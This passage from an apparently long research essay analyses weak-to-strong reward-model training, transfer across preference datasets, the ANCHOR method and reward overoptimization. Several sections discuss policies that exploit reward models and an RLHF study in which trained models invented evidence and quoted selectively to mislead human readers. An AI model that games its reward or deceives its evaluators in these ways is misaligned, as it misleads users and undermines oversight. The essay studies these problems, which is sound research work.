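Averaged over 12 combinations of dataset and model family, naively trained students ended 1.01 points below the ceiling on in-distribution tests, while ANCHOR's students ended 0.11 points above it. By this measure, ANCHOR achieved full recovery. But judging from the published figures, the gap to be recovered averaged only about 2.2 points, so naive training gained roughly 1.2 points and ANCHOR about 2.3. The average naive gain is about equal to the largest gain, in points of accuracy, that a 10% PGR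 could have meant on the ChatGPT comparisons.

Results also differed between the model families. All six naively trained Llama students beat their supervisors, by between 1.0 and 4.9 points, but three of the six Qwen students did worse than theirs. Unlike the base models in the 2023 experiment, the Llama students had already had instruction training, which may have made their judgments about replies easier to draw out, as generative finetuning did. The confidence loss again failed to help on preference data. Students trained with it ended 1.56 points below the ceiling on average, further below than those trained naively.

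## Does the gain hold on new data and under optimization?

If a reward model has learned what makes a response better, it should still be more accurate than its supervisor when the prompts and labelers change, and during reinforcement learning, which searches for responses that score well. Le and colleagues tested whether the gain carries over to new prompts and labelers, using six preference datasets, and it mostly did. The evidence on reinforcement learning is indirect.

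### The same reward models on other datasets

Three of the datasets are about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three are about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Le and colleagues trained a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model on each dataset, then tested all three on that dataset and on the other two in its category. They did this with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion, which gives 12 in-distribution tests and 24 out-of-distribution ones.

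Naively trained students beat their supervisors in 9 of the 12 in-distribution tests, with PGRs from −89% to about 1,000%. The extreme values come from dividing by very small gaps between supervisor and ceiling. With Qwen models on Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scored 71.05%, the student 71.50% and the ceiling 71.31%, so the PGR was a 0.45-point gain divided by a 0.26-point gap, or 173%. The ceiling's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.72 points across three training runs. If it had been 0.3 points lower, the gap would have been −0.04 points and the same student would have had a PGR of about −1,100%.

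Averaging such ratios doesn't help. The students ended a point below the ceiling on average, but their 12 PGRs average about 141%, which would put them above it. Dividing the average gain by the average gap is more stable and gives 54%.

The table also uses this approach for the out-of-distribution tests. It gives average results, in percentage points, for naive training, calculated from the published accuracies. In both cases, the gap is between the supervisor and a strong model trained on gold labels from the same source dataset.

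| Models | Gain, same dataset | Gap, same dataset | Gain, other datasets | Gap, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Qwen | −0.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

On other datasets, the students beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 tests. Their average gain was twice as large as on the dataset they were trained on, and they recovered 68% of the gap rather than 54%. Recovery rose for Qwen but fell from 84% to 65% for Llama, whose gap grew more than its gain did. The 24 tests are not independent, because they involve only 12 combinations of dataset and model family. Still, the results are good evidence that the accuracy claim holds beyond the dataset that supplied the labels.

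### Why the students still fall far short

Le and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that in-distribution success can hide poor transfer. Naive students ended 1.01 points below the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.37 points below it on others, which looks like a sixfold increase in the shortfall.

But the ceiling is a different model in the second comparison. For a student trained on source dataset $S$ and tested on target dataset $T$, the ceiling is a strong model trained on gold labels from $T$ itself. Write $A(\cdot, T)$ for accuracy on $T$, and $m_S$ and $m_T$ for strong models trained on gold labels from $S$ and $T$. The gap then splits into two parts:

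$$A(m_T, T) - A(\text{student}, T) = \underbrace{A(m_T, T) - A(m_S, T)}_{\text{cost of changing dataset}} + \underbrace{A(m_S, T) - A(\text{student}, T)}_{\text{cost of weak labels}}.$$

The first part of the shortfall averages 5.22 points and the second averages 1.15. Weak labels therefore lower the students' accuracy about as much on new data as on their own data (1.15 points against 1.01). The first part also affects strong models trained on good labels from a different dataset.

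Some individual transfers went badly. When the Llama models moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the student's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 54.4%. The supervisor fell to 53.0% and the strong model trained on gold labels fell to 61.0%, so the student recovered only 1.4 of the 8.0 points between them. Always picking the longer response would have been more accurate than the student, because the longer response is preferred in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs.

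These datasets differ in what they measure. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People compared the responses in both, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. Even a model with a good concept of helpfulness would lose some accuracy from one dataset to another, because the labelers disagree.

Successful transfer doesn't prove the concept claim either, because a shortcut can transfer too. The preferred response is longer in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% in the harmlessness ones. A head that read out length would therefore beat chance on every dataset in its category. The naive students scored between 68% and 74% on UltraFeedback after training on other datasets, so they had learned more than length, but the datasets may share other cues that nobody has measured. Anthropic's study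 of automated researchers found that shortcuts could also pass out-of-distribution tests on math and code.

How a student compares with its supervisor can vary widely between datasets. Le and colleagues also tried SEAM, a method in which the strong model writes reasons for and against each response, based on stated principles, and the weak model then picks the label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 15.7 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but 10.0 points above it on Anthropic Helpful, where it also beat the gold-trained model. Perhaps the strong model's reasons made the labels less dependent on the particular tastes of HelpSteer3's annotators. But averaged over all 24 transfers, SEAM did worse than naive training.

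### Keeping the student close to where it started

Le and colleagues suspect that the starting model already represents preferences in a way that works across datasets, and that finetuning on one dataset's weak labels shifts its activations toward features specific to that dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, limits this shift by penalizing changes to the student's last-layer activations. Training with ANCHOR takes about 14% longer.

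ANCHOR raised the average gain on other datasets from 2.4 to 3.4 points, and cut the accuracy lost to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. Anchored students were more accurate than naive ones in 17 of the 24 transfers. Almost half of the total improvement comes from two transfers, from HelpSteer3 to each of the other helpfulness datasets with Llama models. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty in this setting, although only by accuracy on HelpSteer3. Across the other 22 transfers, the average improvement over naive training was about 0.6 points.

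They compared several other ways of limiting finetuning in that same setting. The figures are gains over the supervisor, in points.

| Training method | Gain on Anthropic Helpful | Gain on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Fewer trainable weights | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Early stopping | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every restriction helped on both datasets, so naive finetuning did some avoidable damage here. Limiting changes to the activations was one of the better ways to prevent it.

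In one transfer, with Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the anchored student did worse than its supervisor. It scored 56.8%, while the supervisor and the naive student both scored 59.4%. Other anchoring strengths and layers did no better. The strong model trained on gold labels scored only 58.4%, so bad labels can't be the main problem. What Qwen learns from HelpSteer3 seems to be of little use on Anthropic Helpful.

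Anchoring fits the idea that the starting model already had a general concept of a better response, which finetuning should disturb as little as possible. But the starting models had already been instruction-trained, unlike the base models Burns and colleagues used. Instruction training often includes human preferences, so some of what ANCHOR preserves may come from earlier preference labels and not from pretraining. Also, the students were anchored, but the ceiling they were compared with was not. If anchoring helps models trained on gold labels just as much, it's a better way to finetune in general, and the gain is weak evidence about learning from weak labels.

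Le and colleagues also froze the finetuned Llama networks and fitted new linear heads on gold HelpSteer3 labels. On HelpSteer3, the head on the naive student's activations reached 71.1% and the head on the anchored student's reached 75.2%. On Anthropic Helpful, they reached 55.1% and 60.0%. The anchored activations therefore contain more information about preferences that a linear head can use. There is no comparison with the same head on the untouched starting model, which would show whether naive training had destroyed that information or anchored training had added it. The datasets also differ in prompts, response styles and labeling rules all at once, and Le and colleagues don't claim that drifting activations are the only cause of poor transfer.

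### Rare errors become common under selection

A new dataset changes the test pairs without regard to the reward model's mistakes. Optimization changes them in exactly the direction of those mistakes.

Suppose a supervisor ranks 65% of pairs correctly. Its student ranks 70% of ordinary pairs correctly, but gives its highest scores to responses with a made-up citation, which are bad. If 1% of responses have a made-up citation, about 2% of pairs contain exactly one such response, and the student gets those pairs wrong. Its overall accuracy is then $0.98 \times 70\% \approx 69\%$, still above the supervisor's 65%.

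Now let a developer generate $n$ responses to each prompt and keep the one that the student scores highest, a procedure called best-of-$n$ sampling. The chosen response has a made-up citation whenever at least one of the $n$ does, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. That is 4% for $n = 4$, 47% for $n = 64$ and 92% for $n = 256$. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it makes the language model produce such responses more often. (Researchers call the language model being trained this way the policy.)

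Suppose instead that each score is the response's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has the same variance as quality, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. Halving the noise variance raises accuracy to 80% and puts the response chosen by best-of-$n$ 15% further above average in true quality. That percentage is the same for every $n$, so heavier selection doesn't reduce it. Whether a weak-to-strong gain survives optimization therefore depends on which kind of error the student still makes.

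*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a practical example of the first kind, a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Average results can also hide the problem. In *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies trained on learned visual rewards, overall task success rose while one type of failure became more common. A policy trained on a more accurate reward model could likewise be better on average but worse in one important respect.

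### Overoptimization with perfect labels

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimization against a reward model continues. Because human judgments are expensive, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score from this model as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a policy against each one.

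The smaller model's own score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Goodhart's law describes this pattern: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They track the amount of optimization with the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score is well described by

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

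The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger, so larger reward models tolerate more optimization. Training on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, regardless of their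 size and how much data they were trained on.

The larger reward models in this experiment became better stand-ins for the model that supplied the labels, which was also the standard of quality. This doesn't establish that a strong student is more robust just because it is larger than its supervisor. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the weak supervisor supplies the labels, so a larger student might just be a more robust imitation of the supervisor, including its mistakes.

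The labels here contained no errors by the experiment's own standard, so cleaning up preference labels can't entirely prevent overoptimization. Noise alone can't explain the fall in true quality, because in the example with normally distributed noise, the true quality of the chosen response rises more slowly than its score but never falls. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

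They name a second source of overoptimization that their setup leaves out, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Weak labels increase that mismatch.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. Collecting fresh labels on the policy's new responses should help more. If a developer retrains the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals, the researchers' formula predicts an additional gold score of $\beta d \log k$, at least until the intervals get very short. Fresh labels from a weak supervisor would be cheap but would repeat its systematic errors.

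Aouad and colleagues' limit on what can be learned from comparisons also implies a limit on how far to optimize. The early gain grows like the square root of the KL divergence, while the largest gain that $M$ comparisons can support grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$. A sensible KL budget would then grow only like $\log M$, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would only double it.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. This matters because most weak-to-strong experiments that train a policy on preferences use DPO.

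### Policies that learn to convince people

A policy could also learn to fool the people whose judgments the reward model imitates. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in ordinary RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one experiment, they used a reward model fitted to human preferences from Chatbot Arena to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Then 35 experienced readers had the story and up to three minutes per question to decide which answer was right.

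After training, readers approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained models invented evidence or quoted selectively. A programming experiment had a similar result, although its reward came from passing two simple tests rather than from a reward model.

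This result is less direct evidence than it first appeared that optimization amplifies "what people approve of" at the expense of "correct". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model scored arguments about a story it never saw. The policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, and by GPT-4o's estimate about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that excerpt. The reward model could therefore hardly reward correct answers, and the policy had little chance of learning to give them.

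Chandna and colleagues reran this experiment with a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other ways to check the arguments.

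Chandna and colleagues found similar flaws in the other two experiments. In a second experiment with stories, the reward model hadn't seen the stories either, and about a third of the programming problems were cut short. But they corrected and reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the study with human readers, so we don't know whether the new model's remaining wrong answers were more convincing. They don't doubt that optimizing for approval can produce misleading models, but I would put little weight on the original effect sizes.

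The rerun is itself useful evidence. The reward model was trained on ordinary human preferences, which favor persuasiveness as well as correctness. Reinforcement learning against it made the answers much more accurate when it could check arguments against the story. Otherwise, its scores had to depend almost entirely on persuasiveness. A head can read out correctness only if the network has enough information to determine it.

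### Has anyone optimized against a weak-to-strong reward model?

As of early October 2026, no published study seems to have used reinforcement learning to train a policy against a reward model that had learned from a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues skipped this step in 2023, and Le and colleagues leave it to future work.

In a small best-of-4 test, Llama reward models had to pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Naive students trained on UltraFeedback itself picked the best response 53.6% of the time, and those trained on the other two helpfulness datasets did so about 45% of the time. ANCHOR added between 1.1 and 3.7 points. The results include no supervisor or ceiling for comparison, so they don't show whether the weak-to-strong gain holds under even this much selection.

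Best-of-4 is also very mild optimization. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log 4 - 3/4 \approx 0.64$, whereas Gao and colleagues went up to best-of-60,000, where the divergence is about 10. Even with so little optimization, pairwise accuracy did not fully predict best-of-4 performance. Two students trained with the confidence loss on different datasets both ranked 70.5% of pairs correctly, but one picked the best of four responses 47.1% of the time and the other 44.2%.

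Other recent weak-to-strong work trains policies differently. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) compares a weak model before and after alignment to generate better responses, then trains the strong model on them with finetuning and DPO. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, but its reward doesn't come from a weakly supervised reward model. It rescales the strong model's updates according to how training changed a weak model.

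In the closest test at scale, Wen and colleagues trained a Claude assistant against a reward model whose labels came from Claude's own pretrained version. They describe this kind of method as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision. This assistant and a comparison assistant each trained for 250,000 episodes, and the one with the self-labeled reward model improved faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. A reward model without human labels can therefore support a realistic training run, at least when another reward model from the same company scores the results.

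Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question of robustness in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, using math problems, whose answers can be checked. They trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, without any labels. It looked for the first mistake in each of several solutions and was rewarded when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rated the whole set of verdicts as plausible. The trained model was up to 15 points more accurate than the same Qwen model judging each solution separately.

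Gadetsky and colleagues then used the unsupervised process reward model as the reward in reinforcement learning and compared it with one trained on gold labels for the same solutions. Policies quickly learned to exploit the gold-trained model. They exploited the unsupervised one less often and less severely, and several of the policies trained with it ended up more accurate. The researchers found this surprising, and the reason isn't clear. Perhaps fitting a model's own judgments changes its activations less than fitting outside labels does, which would resemble the benefit of anchoring. Better labels didn't produce a safer target for optimization here, so a student that is less accurate than its ceiling might still be the better reward.

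The missing experiment would take fairly little extra compute, because it adds only one model to Gao and colleagues' design. The gold reward model would label pairs for a small supervisor, the supervisor would label new pairs for a larger student, and a ceiling model of the student's size would learn from gold labels. Researchers would then optimize the same policy against each of the three and plot the gold score. If the student's curve peaks later and higher than its supervisor's, the gain holds under optimization. If the two curves peak at about the same place, the student has corrected errors on ordinary pairs but kept the ones that a policy would exploit.
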